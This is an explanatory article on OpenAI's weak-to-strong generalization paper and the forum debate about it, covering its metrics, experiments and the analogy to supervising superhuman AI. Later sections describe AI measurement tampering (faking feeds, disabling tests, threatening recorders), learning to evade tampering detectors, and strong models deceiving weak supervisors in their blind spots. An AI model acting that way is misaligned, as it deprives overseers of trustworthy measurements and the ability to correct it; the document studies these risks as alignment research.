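# The LessWrong and Alignment Forum discussion of OpenAI's weak-to-strong generalization paper

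## What the paper did and where it was discussed

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large language model, trained on answers from a smaller, less capable model, becomes more accurate than the smaller model. Researchers on OpenAI's Superalignment team introduced the term in December 2023. OpenAI had formed the team that July to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Some readers responded on LessWrong, a public discussion site with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI, and on the Alignment Forum, a smaller sister site for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

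Companies train chat assistants using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's responses and further training makes the highly rated kind more common. This works only as long as the raters can tell a good response from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) considers what happens when they no longer can. Its example is an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. Some ratings would be wrong, and nobody knows how a much more capable model would generalize from them.

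In 2023, nobody could directly test how well humans can supervise models more capable than themselves, because no such models existed. According to "Weak-to-Strong Generalization," earlier research had either stayed with theory and toy problems or studied humans supervising existing models, which left out the difficulty of supervising a more capable one. The paper's experiments used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. People already knew the correct answers to the tasks, so the experimenters could check how well the large model performed.

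Training rewards the large model for matching the small model's answers, mistakes included, and a perfect match would leave it exactly as good as the small model. It could still do better because it has already learned a great deal from pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some internal grasp of whether the code does what someone asked for. On this view, the small model only has to show the large model which task to do, and the large model can then apply what it already knows. Researchers call this elicitation.

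### The three models and the score

Each experiment has three steps.

1. The experimenters take a small pretrained model and finetune it (train it further) on ground truth labels, which are the correct answers in a dataset. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples, and it gets some of them wrong.
2. They finetune a much larger pretrained model on the weak supervisor's labels. This model is the strong student, and it never trains on the correct answers.
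3. They finetune a copy of the same large model on ground truth labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do on the task when its training data contain no mistakes from the supervisor.

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the weak supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept related examples, such as several questions about one passage, in the same half. The weak labels were probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, so the student could also learn from the supervisor's confidence. For chess, they used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for testing.

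To compare results across tasks, the authors needed a measure that did not depend on how hard each task was. They defined performance gap recovered (PGR) as

PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong student 75% and the strong ceiling 90%. The student has covered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 50%. PGR is 0% if the student only matches its supervisor, 100% if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

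PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. A supervisor at 60%, a student at 62.5% and a ceiling at 65% also give a PGR of 50%, though the student has gained only 2.5 points. When the gap is that narrow, a little noise in any of the three scores changes PGR a lot. PGR also overstates the share of the gap the student recovered if finetuning on correct answers fails to bring out everything the large model can do, because the true gap is then wider than the measured one.

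### What "GPT-2-level" means

Much of the paper's publicity relied on a comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-4. OpenAI's announcement of 14 December 2023, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, describes using "a GPT‑2‑level model to elicit most of GPT‑4's capabilities". Burns and colleagues ran the experiments on a series of models from the GPT-4 family, not on the released GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The models in the series share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining dataset but differ in size, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. "GPT-2-level" refers to a small model in this series with roughly the ability of GPT-2.

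This design makes for a clean experiment because the supervisor and student differ mainly in size. They also learned from the same text, which would not be true of a person and a machine. Outsiders could not repeat the work exactly because OpenAI released code but not the models.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that works with openly available models, later ran the basic experiment with Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B as the small supervisor and Meta's Llama 3 8B as the larger student. It found consistent weak-to-strong generalization across 21 language datasets, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models or on a supervisor and student from the same family.

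### Results from naive finetuning

In the simplest version of the experiment, called naive finetuning, Burns and colleagues trained the strong student on the weak labels using only the ordinary training objective. They tried this in three settings.

| Setting | What the model predicts | PGR with naive finetuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | One of two labels, such as whether an answer is correct | About half for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | PGR rises |
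| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | Which of two responses people preferred | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | Little or no improvement |

The 22 language tasks are public benchmarks that cover ethical judgments, common sense, reading comprehension, sentiment and similar subjects. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" turned all of them into two-way choices and balanced the answers, so that guessing scores 50%. Students beat their supervisors in almost all cases, and PGR rose with the size of either model. The figure of "about half" applies to GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the widest gap in the series, the median PGR was only about 25%.

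While developing their methods for the language tasks, Burns and colleagues repeatedly compared their student models with the correct answers, which can tune a method to its own test and make the results less reliable. To guard against this, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development. For confidentiality, they also replaced the dataset names in their plots with randomly ordered numbers, so readers can see that some tasks went much better than others, but not which ones.

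In the chess experiments, the models had seen games by fairly strong players (rated 1800 or above) during pretraining, but those games recorded the moves people made, while the task was to find the best move in a puzzle. When the gap between supervisor and student was small, the student recovered a good share of the difference. For any given supervisor, however, a larger student recovered a smaller share. This trend is discouraging for extending the result to superhuman systems, where the gap would keep growing. The language tasks showed the opposite trend, and the paper offers no settled explanation for the difference.

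The worst results came from reward modeling, the setting closest to the practical problem. A reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and RLHF then trains the assistant against those predictions. Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's own comparison data for ChatGPT. Even when the two models were fairly close in size, the student seldom recovered more than a fifth of the performance gap. They measured the reward model's accuracy but did not train an assistant with it, so the experiments don't show what would happen once an assistant starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

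"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes it as encouraging that students outperformed their supervisors even with such simple training. But it also concludes that this kind of naive human supervision would not be enough for superhuman models, and that aligning them would take "qualitatively new techniques". The second conclusion is easy to miss, and some readers who treated the paper as a claim of success were arguing against a stronger claim than it made.

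### Attempts to recover more of the gap

Burns and colleagues then tried several ways to improve on naive finetuning. The best known is the auxiliary confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. It raised PGR on the language tasks to nearly 80%, which is the basis for the announcement's phrase about "most" of GPT-4's capabilities. OpenAI also acknowledged in the announcement that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data.

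For chess, the paper used bootstrapping. The tiny supervisor labeled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labeled new puzzles for a larger one, which in turn labeled new puzzles for the final student. This follows an old idea in AI alignment, that people could align a system slightly more capable than themselves and then use it to help align the next. Bootstrapping suits chess because naive finetuning worked well there when the gap between supervisor and student was small. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the student, whereas it had flattened out under naive finetuning. In preliminary tests, the same procedure helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

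For reward modeling they tried generative finetuning. Before the student saw any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations and candidate responses, without the information about which response people had preferred. This was meant to make the relevant concepts more prominent inside the model, so that weak labels could pick them out more easily. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the moment the student scored best on the correct answers, PGR reached 30 to 40%. They point out that this combination is not a usable method, because someone who needs weak supervision has no correct answers with which to choose that moment. Also, people or stronger models had written some of the responses, so generative finetuning may have given the student examples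 of good work that a real superhuman system would lack.

None of the methods worked in all three settings. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes them as proofs of concept and advises against treating them as ready for use. It also says the setup may be easier than the real problem, because the strong models may imitate their supervisors less readily than future models would, and because they may have already seen similar tasks in pretraining.

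Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) published the peer-reviewed version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, with the same abstract as the preprint. OpenAI had dissolved the team in May 2024, but its measure, PGR, stayed in use. In 2026 Anthropic, the rival developer of the Claude models, set nine automated research agents to raise PGR on a dataset of chat preferences, with the 2023 method as the baseline to beat.

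### The forum threads

The discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum consisted of a few posts spread over nearly two years.

- In December 2023 Leo Gao, one of the paper's primary authors, posted the abstract on the Alignment Forum with links to the paper and the announcement. The post has four comments there. One is a long objection to the analogy with superhuman AI. Another is a single line that recommends the paper's appendix on the wider alignment plan. A third proposes that the student should choose test cases for the supervisor to label, and the last welcomes the paper and expresses curiosity about the confidence loss.
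- A separate link post on LessWrong drew at least three comments. Two are an exchange about whether the authors' plan can put off hard philosophical questions, and one argues that the strong model had already met much of the material in pretraining.
- A later LessWrong post summarized the paper as a set of questions and answers, meant to take a minute to read. Its writer had no connection with the authors and was trying to extend their work. It drew a comment from someone who had not yet read the paper.
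- Also in December 2023, Ansh, in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared the paper's approach with scalable oversight, the family of methods that strengthen the human supervisor, for example with AI critiques or debate. Three other people, whom the post names as Buck, Ryan and Fabien, helped substantially with the writing.
- In January 2025 an Alignment Forum member asked whether weak-to-strong generalization is an alignment technique at all, and what such a technique would consist of. Charlie Steiner, a regular contributor, gave the one answer.
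- In November 2025 an essay with the same short title as the paper, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), offered a mathematical account of why a strong student might or might not imitate a weak teacher. One reader questioned its central example, and the essayist replied. The essayist had finished it against a midnight deadline and admits that the formal details are rushed.

That makes at least eleven comments, not counting any replies to Ansh's post. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, where more people can comment, so the LessWrong copies may have a few more. The discussion is still too small to show what either site's readers thought as a whole. Some participants had read only part of the paper. The commenter who wrote the long objection to the analogy said they had not looked at every section and that the paper might already address one of their points.

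Part of the explanation may be that some likely critics had already commented on the paper before it was published. Paul Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo, Richard Ngo and Fabien Roger, all of whom write on these forums, gave feedback on earlier drafts, according to the paper's acknowledgments. There is no public thread recording any objections they raised or any changes made in response.

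## Is a small model supervising a large one like a human supervising a superhuman AI?

The longest comment in the Alignment Forum thread is about this analogy. The commenter begins by saying they are confused about how the experiment resembles aligning a superintelligent model. The analogy depends on four premises, and each must hold both for the small model in the experiments and for people in the future.

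1. The supervisor is less capable than the student.
2. Some of the supervisor's labels are wrong as a result.
3. The student already has the knowledge that the task requires, so the supervisor only has to bring it out.
4. The student should do what the supervisor intended, even where the supervisor's labels point elsewhere.

Burns and colleagues say their setup removes one of the main differences between earlier experiments and the problem of humans supervising superhuman AI, and they list other differences that remain.

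In the experiments, the small model is worse than the large one at nearly everything. A human supervising a superhuman AI would have less uniform weaknesses. For example, someone who can't read a million lines of code may still know exactly what the software is for.

People also make different mistakes than small models do. A small model errs because it lacks capacity, while a person may prefer an answer because it flatters them, to use another commenter's example from the thread. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that today's weak models may make different errors from future human supervisors. They suggest checking whether the results are similar when third-grade children supervise the strongest current models.

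Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the paper with Burns and colleagues, stated the premise in a post on the day of its release that superhuman systems should intuitively "know" whether they are acting safely. A later theoretical paper, *A Statistical Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proves that weaker feedback can train a stronger model by eliciting knowledge already latent in it. The proof assumes the knowledge is there. In OpenAI's experiments, the strong ceiling, a strong model trained on correct answers, gives some evidence that it is. Nobody could train such a ceiling for a superhuman model's judgments about its own code, because nobody would have the correct answers.

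The premise about intent is also easier to check in the experiments, because the correct answers that the small model learned from can stand in for what it was "trying" to do. A human supervisor's intent may not be recorded anywhere except in the labels.

### Preferences and mistakes

The paper counts exact copying as failure, but the commenter begins with a case where it could reasonably be called good news. If a very capable model trained on people's preferences copied them exactly as expressed, it would not have replaced them with others that it treats as correct.

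Suppose a company asks a superhuman assistant for a million lines of code to run its payments. The assistant writes two versions, and a reviewer chooses version A because it keeps customer data inside the country, as the company wants, and because it looks secure to her. But version A has a security hole that she missed. The company wants the model to copy her judgment about where to keep the data without copying her mistake about security, but the training data record only that she chose A.

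So the commenter is right that disagreeing with the supervisor isn't good in itself. It helps on questions whose answers don't depend on what the supervisor wants, such as whether code has a security hole or which chess move is best. Many of the paper's tasks are of this kind.

The reward-modeling task is different because the "correct answer" is which response people preferred. A student that beats the small model there has moved closer to human preferences, so a model doesn't score higher by overruling people. But when the analogy puts humans in the small model's place, their preferences become the weak labels, and a student could depart from them either by correcting a mistake or by ignoring a wish. PGR can't be used to tell which has happened without an independent record of what the people wanted.

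### Labels nobody can give with confidence

The commenter does grant one case for departing from human labels. People may know their broad aims, such as doing a good job and not hurting anyone, without knowing which low-level action serves those aims. They would then choose more or less at random between two options they couldn't understand. The commenter asks why anyone would train a model on such labels, since people who noticed they were guessing would surely stop and try something else.

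The commenter is clearly right about the case where the reviewer understands nothing about the difference between the two versions of the payment system. Her choices are then random, so collecting more of them provides no information about security.

But she can probably do better than guessing. She can run tests, read a summary and inspect a few files. Suppose this lets her pick the more secure version 60% of the time, with her mistakes scattered at random. Over 10,000 comparisons she would pick it about 6,000 times, while guessing would rarely give a count outside the range of 4,900 to 5,100. A student that can already distinguish secure code from insecure code has a good chance of working out what she is looking for.

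Now suppose she is right 90% of the time but misses the same type of hole every time. Her labels are more accurate, but they consistently teach the student that this type of hole doesn't matter. So the accuracy of the labels is a poor guide to whether they are safe to train on. In synthetic experiments, Burns and colleagues similarly found that students recovered well from random errors but poorly from errors that were easy to predict.

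The objection is therefore strongest where supervisors understand nothing, and weaker across the wide range of cases where they understand something. Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, also describes a plan that avoids asking supervisors to guess. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he gives the example of getting a large model to tell the truth on difficult questions that people can't answer. He would train it on questions people can answer, so that it learns the concept of truth and applies it to the difficult ones. Similarly, the company's reviewers would label small programs that they can check, and the model would have to apply the same standard to the million lines.

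The main experiments don't test this plan directly, because the small model labels easy and hard examples alike. Burns and colleagues come closer in an appendix on "easy-to-hard generalization", where they train models on correct answers to easy examples and test them on harder ones.

The chess puzzles have Elo ratings, which reflect how difficult human players find them. The experimenters trained models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1300. Across the full test set, these models did better than the same models without finetuning, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above, they did about the same or slightly worse.

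For the language tasks, the authors measured difficulty by how large a model had to be to get an example right consistently. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples into training, so models learned less from easy examples alone, even when every label was correct. Still, large models trained on easy examples often performed well. Preliminary tests with GPT-4 ranking difficulty gave better results, but the authors warn that noise in the rankings may have made the task look easier than it was.

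These results give Leike's plan mixed support. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear whether the setup with flawed labels on everything or the one with good labels on easy cases is more relevant to superhuman models.

Another commenter proposed a way to get useful labels from a limited supervisor. The student would first form competing hypotheses about how the supervisor labels examples, including the supervisor's systematic mistakes. It would then write test cases that distinguish between those hypotheses and are simple enough for the supervisor to label accurately. After training on the answers, it would repeat the process. For the payment system, the student might write two ten-line programs, one with the suspected hole, and ask the reviewer which is safer.

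The last commenter in the thread liked the proposal but warned that a student that gets better at predicting the supervisor's labels will do worse on the real task if the supervisor makes systematic mistakes and the plan relies on the student's own tendencies to correct them. The proposal therefore depends on the student keeping its prediction of what the supervisor would say separate from its prediction of what is true.

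### Telling the model what to do

The commenter who wrote the long objection suggests an alternative to preference labels. They argue that language models are good at language and at human-like intuition, and that developers can finetune them to follow instructions in general, so people could tell a superintelligent model what they want in plain words. The commenter presents this as a simple baseline that any more elaborate method should have to beat, and expects it to work better than labels that everyone knows are bad.

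The proposal depends on the model generalizing from human-level tasks to superhuman ones. Developers would train it on many instructions paired with behavior that people can check, because the tasks are only human-level. The commenter thinks the model would learn the obvious rule of doing whatever the instruction says, and that it would be bizarre for it to learn to follow instructions except when a task requires superhuman intelligence.

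In the payment case, the company would tell the assistant to build the system, keep customer data secure and report any weakness it knows of. But the training data also fits another plausible rule, which is to do whatever a reviewer would judge to be following the instruction. On small programs the two rules lead to the same behavior, because reviewers notice most faults. On a million lines of code they can differ, since the assistant could satisfy the reviewer without securing the system. Burns and colleagues discuss this possibility as the "human simulator" problem, a name from earlier theoretical work.

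They also say that weak-to-strong methods might have to elicit a model's judgment of whether a given behavior faithfully follows a user's instruction. If nobody can tell whether the assistant followed the instruction, giving the instruction doesn't remove the need for supervision. The commenter's more modest claim, that plain instructions would beat bad preference data, could still be true.

Burns and colleagues compared finetuning with prompting on seven language tasks. The prompts described the task briefly, with or without five worked examples. Prompting worked poorly for small models but improved sharply with model size. For the largest models, prompting with five correctly labeled examples was competitive with full finetuning on many tasks. When a weak supervisor labeled the five examples instead, prompting the largest students worked about as well as naive finetuning on weak labels,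 or better. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally beat both.

This gives the commenter some support, though the commenter proposed a different test. The students were pretrained models without instruction training, and the tasks were ones that people can do and that may have appeared in the pretraining data. The paper argues that prompting encourages a model to produce a useful kind of human text, while finetuning encourages it to output what it knows, however it learned it. Its case for finetuning rests partly on a prediction that this difference will matter more with superhuman models.

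A participant in a related LessWrong thread found it "totally plausible" that simply asking the model, and relying on it to generalize from data people understand, would work even for quite powerful systems, but wanted to start work on harder cases now in case this approach failed.

Neither side claims to have solved the case of a model that is already deceiving its developers. The commenter says all of these techniques would be equally useless in that case, and the authors' plan assumes that it won't arise in models that have only been through pretraining. The two sides still disagree about the empirical question of whether a habit of following instructions, learned on tasks that people can check, carries over more reliably than a concept such as "secure code" to tasks that they can't. The easy-to-hard experiments are only indirect evidence on this, because they tested neither instruction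 following nor superhuman tasks.

### Right values or poor understanding

The commenter also doubted whether the reward-modeling experiment matched the situation it was meant to represent, in which the supervisor has the right values but can't tell which action serves them. A small reward model might instead have learned the wrong values, for instance by treating length or politeness as quality.

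Two reviewers of the payment code might choose the insecure version equally often for different reasons. One wants customer data protected but can't spot security holes. The other spots them easily but doesn't think the data are worth protecting. A model that overrules the first reviewer helps her get what she wants, while a model that overrules the second replaces her values with someone else's.

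The experiment only partly separates these cases. The small model and the strong ceiling both learned from human comparisons, so they had the same target. The small model could still have missed that target by misunderstanding the conversations or by learning a crude version of what people like. Accuracy counts both kinds of error the same way, so the low PGR in this setting can't show which kind the student failed to correct.

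### What Appendix G answers

The one-line reply to the long objection was a recommendation to read Appendix G. The appendix explains how weak-to-strong generalization fits into the wider plan for aligning superhuman AI that Leike and his co-author Ilya Sutskever proposed earlier in 2023.

The plan starts with a model capable enough to automate machine learning research, especially alignment research. Developers would align that model using the best available methods, including RLHF, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong techniques. They would check the result by trying to provoke bad behavior and by studying the model's internal workings. The model would then use a lot of computing power to research how to align far smarter systems. The appendix proposes weak-to-strong techniques to help align this first automated researcher, not to align a superintelligence in one step.

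Burns and colleagues list six assumptions behind this plan:

- Pretrained models will be highly intelligent without having long-term goals of their own, so they won't be deceptive from the start.
- The concepts that developers elicit will hold up when they train another model against them, or will need to withstand only a little of that pressure.
- Concepts such as honesty will be natural to the future model, and it will extend them to new cases in a way people would endorse if they understood everything it understood.
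- AI progress will be gradual enough for people to use somewhat superhuman models to finish the work on alignment before superintelligence arrives.
- The first models that can automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman.
- Developers can align such a model well enough to avoid egregious catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values.

The best answer to the worry about random labels is the assumption that the supervised model is moderately superhuman. The authors suggest, for example, that the gap in effective computing power between supervisor and model might be no more than a factor of 10,000, compared with about ten million in their own experiments. If they are right, human supervisors of the first automated researcher would be limited but not clueless. But they also say in the appendix that this model will probably be qualitatively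 superhuman in important ways, so a reviewer might still be guessing about some of its work.

The appendix partly answers the question of which kind of imitation people want. It names four judgments that developers might elicit, namely whether a behavior endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether a behavior follows an instruction, and whether code has security vulnerabilities. A model that departs from a reviewer's mistaken label on truth or code security is correcting her. Judgments about danger involve values as well as facts, so for these the plan relies on the assumption about what people would endorse with full understanding. The appendix states that assumption without arguing for it.

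The appendix also considers having developers question the model by hand, as an oracle, if an elicited concept is not robust enough to serve as a training signal. The company's reviewer might ask whether the payment code contains a backdoor, then ask related questions and look for inconsistent answers. This demands less of the model than training an assistant against its judgments, because no other system is searching for its mistakes.

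Appendix G doesn't include a comparison with plain instructions or address whether the reward-modeling experiment separates values from understanding. The commenter had no answer on those two points. The authors also say they don't consider the assumptions valid by default, and that researchers should test them, work to make them true, or find ways to cope if they fail.

### Can the questions about human values wait?

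The last assumption in the list prompted the exchange on LessWrong. One commenter argued that even if the developers don't need to solve hard philosophical problems, the superhuman researcher model probably will. The commenter thought this would be a very difficult case of weak-to-strong generalization and couldn't see how anyone would know whether it had succeeded. Another replied that the model might not need to solve them if the goal is only to use it for uncontroversial problems such as life extension and making money.

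The objection doesn't contradict the assumption as the authors wrote it. The assumption requires only enough alignment to keep the researcher model from causing an egregious catastrophe, which seems possible without a theory of what is good. For example, a company can forbid its assistant to hide backdoors in payment code without first deciding how to weigh one person's welfare against another's.

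The difficulty returns when the researcher model does the job the plan gives it, which is to work out how to align far smarter systems. Someone then has to decide what those systems should do when people's values conflict. Suppose the payment system could detect domestic abuse from spending patterns. If the reviewer is unsure whether it should alert the police, more technical knowledge won't settle the question.

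The commenter's question about how anyone would know also points to a limit of the test bed. A disputed question about values may have no agreed answer with which to train a strong ceiling or score a student. Researchers could use people's considered judgments instead, but they would then already be taking a position on the philosophical question.

The suggestion about life extension and making money avoids much of this by giving the model a narrower job. It also drops the final stage of the plan in Appendix G, in which the model works on aligning its successors. Limiting the model to the narrower job might be sensible, but it doesn't show that the plan can work without answers about values.

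### More faithful experiments

People could judge the results of an AI's actions, but the commenter who objected to training on incomprehensible actions assumed they would have to judge the actions themselves. A participant in the related LessWrong thread gave the example of an AI trained to design useful proteins. People might not understand why a protein works, but they could measure whether it does. The company could likewise run the payment system for a month and look at losses, complaints and security reports.

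A capable system might then interfere with the measurements, for example by faking a camera feed, disabling tests or threatening the people who record results. This is called measurement tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets for evaluating ways to detect it. In December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's paper appeared, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and Buck Shlegeris connected the two lines of work in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*.

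In their setup, the measurements would be enough to understand the situation if nobody tampered with them, so the supervisor's errors come from tampering rather than from the innocent mistakes a small model makes. The three researchers also hope that tampering leaves traces a detector could find. Failed attempts may produce evidence of wrongdoing. Several measurements may also agree for a different reason when they are faked than when the good result is real. If a powerful model learns to predict the measurements, its internals may reflect that difference, and researchers could look for it there.

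They think this is more likely to work than weak-to-strong generalization in general, because there is more structure to exploit. They also admit they have no precise definition of tampering to use in deciding whether a dataset has the right structure.

Commenters questioned what happens when developers train an AI against a tampering detector. One argued that penalizing detected tampering teaches the AI both to avoid tampering and to avoid detection, and that a smart enough AI would mainly learn to avoid detection. Others pointed out that some tampering is hard to distinguish from ordinary behavior. For example, an assistant rated by its users may gradually become more manipulative without ever crossing a clear line. Those on the other side hoped that tampering would look distinct enough inside the model for a fixed detector to keep working.

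Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem would arise at all. One expected an AI that had first learned the desired behavior to keep it, and thought any sudden shift to tampering would call for a shutdown rather than more training. Another argued in reply that these AIs would need to discover creative strategies, and that it would be hard to let them explore without also letting them find ways to tamper.

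*Super(ficial)-alignment*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, gave the strong model a reason to mislead its supervisor by using training goals that can conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless. It examines weak-to-strong deception, in which a strong model behaves well in areas the weak model knows and badly in areas it doesn't. The payment assistant might similarly make its code faster by dropping security checks in the parts that the reviewer can't follow.

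This setting is closer to the feared situation than the original experiments were, because there the student gained nothing from its supervisor's ignorance. The paper concludes, in the words of its title, that strong models "may" deceive weak ones. Bad behavior outside the supervisor's knowledge doesn't prove deception, since the model may simply never have learned what to do there. The risk to the company is much the same either way. The work also challenges the first assumption in Appendix G, which covers models as they come out of pretraining but not what they might learn when their developers reward two conflicting goals.

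A strong model can also do harm in its supervisor's blind spots without any motive. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues study cases where a strong model becomes confidently wrong about examples its weak teacher doesn't understand. They argue that average accuracy alone doesn't reveal this, because the danger depends on which examples the model is confident or uncertain about. The same concern applies to PGR, which is calculated from average scores. A student could have a PGR of 80% and still confidently mislabel one rare type of security hole as harmless.

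These experiments change what the strong model does or what the supervisor sees. The proposal to use third-graders would change who the supervisor is, which is the part of the analogy that the long objection questions most directly. Children would make human mistakes and have human preferences, and adults could still check the answers. Experimenters could also ask the children what they meant by a label, to find out whether the student model had corrected a mistake or overridden a preference.

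## Did the strong model already know the answers?

The analogy depends on the student already having the knowledge its task requires. In the experiments, the student may have had that knowledge for a reason that won't apply to superhuman models. People have written a great deal about the kinds of questions in the language tests, so the text used to pretrain OpenAI's models may have included human-level answers to the test questions or to very similar ones. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage. They think it highly likely, for example, that the pretraining text contained science questions similar to those in SciQ, one of the 22 language datasets.

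A superhuman model wouldn't have this advantage on its hardest tasks. Nobody has written a security review of a program that no person can understand, so the model would have to learn the skill some other way, such as by finding patterns in data or by trial and error. Burns and colleagues call such knowledge latent and expect it to be harder to bring out than knowledge the model has seen people use.

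The most obvious form of leakage is a test question that appears in the pretraining text. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) looked for leaked questions in two benchmarks, including HellaSwag, one of the 22 tasks. Models were generally more likely to answer leaked questions correctly, but still got some wrong. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model saw the answer key along with the question.

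Removing exact copies wouldn't solve the problem that Burns and colleagues describe. A model that has never seen a SciQ question may still have learned what correct answers look like by reading many people's answers to school science questions. The strong ceiling model has read the same text, so leakage doesn't automatically raise PGR, but it does if weak labels bring out this familiar knowledge more easily than they would bring out latent knowledge.

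### What prompting recovers

A commenter on LessWrong thought leakage was "doing a lot of the work". Based on the paper's comparison of prompting with finetuning on seven language tasks, they guessed that a prompt with five worked examples might recover most of the performance gap. If so, they argued, the strong model didn't need finetuning on the task, and the weak supervisor was only eliciting what the strong model already knew.

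The seven tasks were SciQ, two reading-comprehension sets, one set about social situations and three about ethical judgments. The SciQ prompt was an instruction to read a science question and an answer, then respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. It was zero-shot, meaning it included no worked examples.

The largest models did well when prompted with five correctly labeled examples, which supports the commenter's view that they needed little help. But Burns and colleagues plotted accuracy and didn't calculate PGR for prompting, so the commenter's "majority" (followed by a question mark) is an estimate from the curves. A weak supervisor also can't guarantee that the examples are labeled correctly.

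The fairer comparison uses prompts with five examples that the weak supervisor labeled. The students did worse with these than with correctly labeled examples, so they were not ignoring the labels. But the largest students did about as well with these prompts as after naive finetuning, so the finetuning seems to have added little beyond showing them which task to do. Finetuning with the confidence loss beat prompting, which suggests that five weak examples didn't bring out everything the models knew.

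These results can't show how much of the effect comes from leakage. Larger models retain more of their training data, but they also understand more, and either would improve prompting as models grow. Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because prompting should work especially well on tasks the model predicts will appear in text. They left testing this to future work.

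### Elicitation is the aim

The commenter's conclusion is close to what the authors hoped for. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike describes the goal as eliciting the model's capabilities as if developers could train it on correct answers. A reviewer who can't find the security holes in a million lines of code couldn't teach a model to find them anyway.

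The two sides mostly agree about what happened in the language experiments. It remains uncertain whether success with familiar knowledge predicts success with latent knowledge. Burns and colleagues accept that leakage could make their results overly optimistic.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can contain more knowledge than its answers reveal. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for finetuning the whole model on correct labels. When they first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%, noticeably better than the answers of the model finetuned on weak labels. Finetuning on weak labels had made the right answer easier to read from the activations, even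 though the model didn't always give it. But the probe needed correct labels, so it couldn't be used where nobody has them.

Elicitation may not explain the whole gain, however. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether the weak supervisor also passes on knowledge that the student lacks. They used 15 of the paper's language tasks and 12 pairs of openly available models, and trained the students with a confidence-weighted objective from the OpenAI paper. Their average accuracies were:

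| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training on weak labels | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model finetuned on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also gained all of the supervisor's knowledge | 89.2% |

The "weak" supervisor started out better at these tasks than the strong student because it had already trained on correct answers. To find out where the student's gains came from, Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by which models got them right. The student scored 71.9% on questions that the supervisor got wrong but a strong model finetuned on correct labels got right. They attribute this to elicitation, since the supervisor didn't have the answers. The student scored 42.2% on questions that the supervisor got right but that finetuned model got wrong, which they attribute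 to knowledge from the supervisor.

Some of that 42.2% may be luck. Each question has only two possible answers, so small differences between training runs will turn some wrong answers into right ones. But other evidence also suggests that the supervisor contributed. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from their supervisors' mistakes, and this relationship weakened but remained after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy. If that holds for people, a reviewer who knows things the model doesn't, such as how the company's customers behave, could contribute more than a reminder of what the task is.

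### A student that never saw a label

Burns and colleagues tried to avoid leakage with an experiment on images. Their weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The strong students used DINO models, which learn from unlabeled images during pretraining and can't answer written prompts.

AlexNet labeled pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of categorized photographs. The experimenters left the DINO models unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top of each one, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 pictures. They tested the classifiers on another 10,000. AlexNet's own accuracy was 56.6%.

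| Strong model | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat their supervisor, so weak labels can work even if the student saw no labeled answers in pretraining. This result is the paper's best response to the commenter's worry about leakage.

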